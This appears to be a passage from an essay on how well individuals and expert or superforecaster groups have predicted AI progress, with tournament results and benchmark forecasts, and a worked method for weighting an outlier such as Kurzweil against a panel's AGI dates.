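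Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, publicly predicted how well AI would do by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In a 2022 post quoted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that he had given a gold medal a chance of less than 8% and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. If we take their forecasts as 8% and 16%, an observer who had thought the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by two to one. That is a modest advantage, and Yudkowsky hadn't claimed that gold was likely.

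### How pooled forecasts about AI have turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, also addressed this question. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams for four months and finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

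The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks or the Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
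| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of Olympiad gold, about seven times the superforecasters' estimate, so on this question a reader would have done better to follow one outspoken individual than a group with an excellent record.

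Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants would have. That counts against Mizrahi's claim that experts hardly outperform novices under uncertainty, at least for questions a few years ahead. The median of many participants' forecasts was also more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, by about one standard deviation.

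But even the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute says such algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A Singularity would rapidly transform ordinary life, so the result is only mildly encouraging for Kurzweil, who also forecasts by extending trends.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic about existential risk than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The equal weight view recommends that peers who disagree move to the middle, but the participants did not. They may not have regarded one another as peers, or each may have trusted their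 own reading of the evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel made a similar mistake about coding. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

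This apparent error of almost five years rests on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some AI could solve. With a score of five out of 15, a model's long-run success rate on similar problems could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low, but this miss is weak evidence that the panel's long-range dates are wrong by a similar number of years.

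Forecasters have also done well on some questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. The larger errors again underestimated progress, but these forecasts covered a much shorter period than those made in 2022, which left less room for error.

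### Benchmarks and the Singularity

Forecasters could underestimate AI's scores on every short test and still have a consistent reason to expect a late Singularity, so those errors don't necessarily mean they have the date wrong. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters said what evidence would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. If AI beat people on day-long research tasks, their forecasts would hardly change, since many already expected this by 2027.

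The superforecasters of 2022 expected a long gap between AI passing tests and AI changing the world. Hadshar reports that their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. To qualify, a system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning. In a later survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. If AI passes the four tests decades before 2060, their date will have been badly wrong, but they might still be right about the gap.

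The superforecasters were evidently much less careful with long-range forecasts than with forecasts for the next year, though. In the later survey, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the second period includes the whole of the first and so can't have a lower probability.

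Nobody has yet tested a group's forecasts over a period as long as Kurzweil's. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions that Metaculus users had forecast from 2019, with horizons from six months to a little over six years. Of these, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The 2022 tournament also gives little reason to assume that short-range accuracy carries over to distant events. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

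### When an outlier deserves more weight

A group is least reliable when its members all make the same mistake. Rapid improvement in language models helped to cause all four AI results in the tournament, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Their figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen if the results were independent, but as high as 2.3% if the other three were certain to accompany Olympiad gold.

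An individual who disagrees with the group deserves extra weight if he has a reason the others have overlooked and outsiders can check it. In 2022 that might have been a good argument that larger language models would keep improving at mathematics. His case is stronger if several dated predictions he made from the same argument came true. Expecting faster progress than everyone else is not enough, because the group can already be too optimistic, as the tournament's participants were about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who always bet on faster change than the group expected would have been even further off.

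Kurzweil meets this standard only partly. He published an argument for early human-level AI that many specialists dismissed, but developers did not build today's systems the way he described. The group had also already considered his views. Hadshar quotes one team that thought it wise to "defer somewhat" to people such as Kurzweil who had studied the question at length, while others cited his failed predictions as a reason to expect later dates. A reader who adjusts the group's forecast to give Kurzweil extra weight therefore partly counts him twice.

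A tournament question that closes in 2030 will test the two approaches. Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of them answered. If a follower of Kurzweil gives it 50% and Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the follower over the superforecasters by 50 to 1. If Bostrom doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 2 to 1 (0.99/0.5). An outlier who is only 50% sure can therefore gain much more credibility by being right than they would lose by being wrong.

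### Combining one person's date with a survey

A reader doesn't have to choose between the individual and the group. A simple way to combine them is to average their probabilities for each year:

combined probability = *w* × individual's probability + (1 − *w*) × group's probability

Here *w* is the weight on the individual, from 0 to 1. The group is the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, whose experts give AGI an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. They have published no figure for 2029, so it is assumed to be 5%. The individual is a hypothetical forecaster who shares Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and gives it a 50% chance by 2029, 90% by 2039 and 95% by 2050. These probabilities are invented, since Kurzweil gives none. In both forecasts, the probability is assumed to rise evenly between the stated years.

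| Weight on the individual | Chance of AGI by 2029 | Combined median date | Date from averaging the two medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2057 | 2057 |
| 10% | 10% | 2054 | 2054 |
| 25% | 16% | 2047 | 2050 |
| 50% | 28% | 2037 | 2043 |
| 75% | 39% | 2032 | 2036 |
| 100% | 50% | 2029 | 2029 |

Raising the individual's weight from 10% to 50% brings the combined median 17 years earlier. With equal weights, averaging probabilities gives 2037 and averaging dates gives 2043. The individual is much more confident than the group, so his probabilities rise steeply in the early years and pull the combined median towards him when probabilities are averaged. A forecaster could therefore gain influence over this kind of average by overstating his confidence.

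The earlier calculation about skill suggests a starting point for the weight *w*, if a reader treats *w* as the chance that the individual's forecast is the better one to rely on. In that example, one success would justify a weight of about 14%, which gives a median of 2052. Three independent successes would justify about 59%, which gives 2035. These weights are rough, because the 5% share of skilled forecasters was an assumption, and skill at predicting gadgets or test scores may not extend to AGI.

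The group's figures also understate its uncertainty, because they describe the median expert's view. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Averaging every expert's probabilities would include that disagreement and probably give a higher chance of AGI by 2029, since a few experts expect it very soon. The individual forecaster would then look like less of an outlier.

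All these dates are for AGI. With equal weights, the Singularity would come in 2053 if it followed AGI by sixteen years, as Kurzweil predicts, or in 2038 if it followed by one year. That fifteen-year difference is almost as large as the effect of raising the weight on the individual from 10% to 50%.
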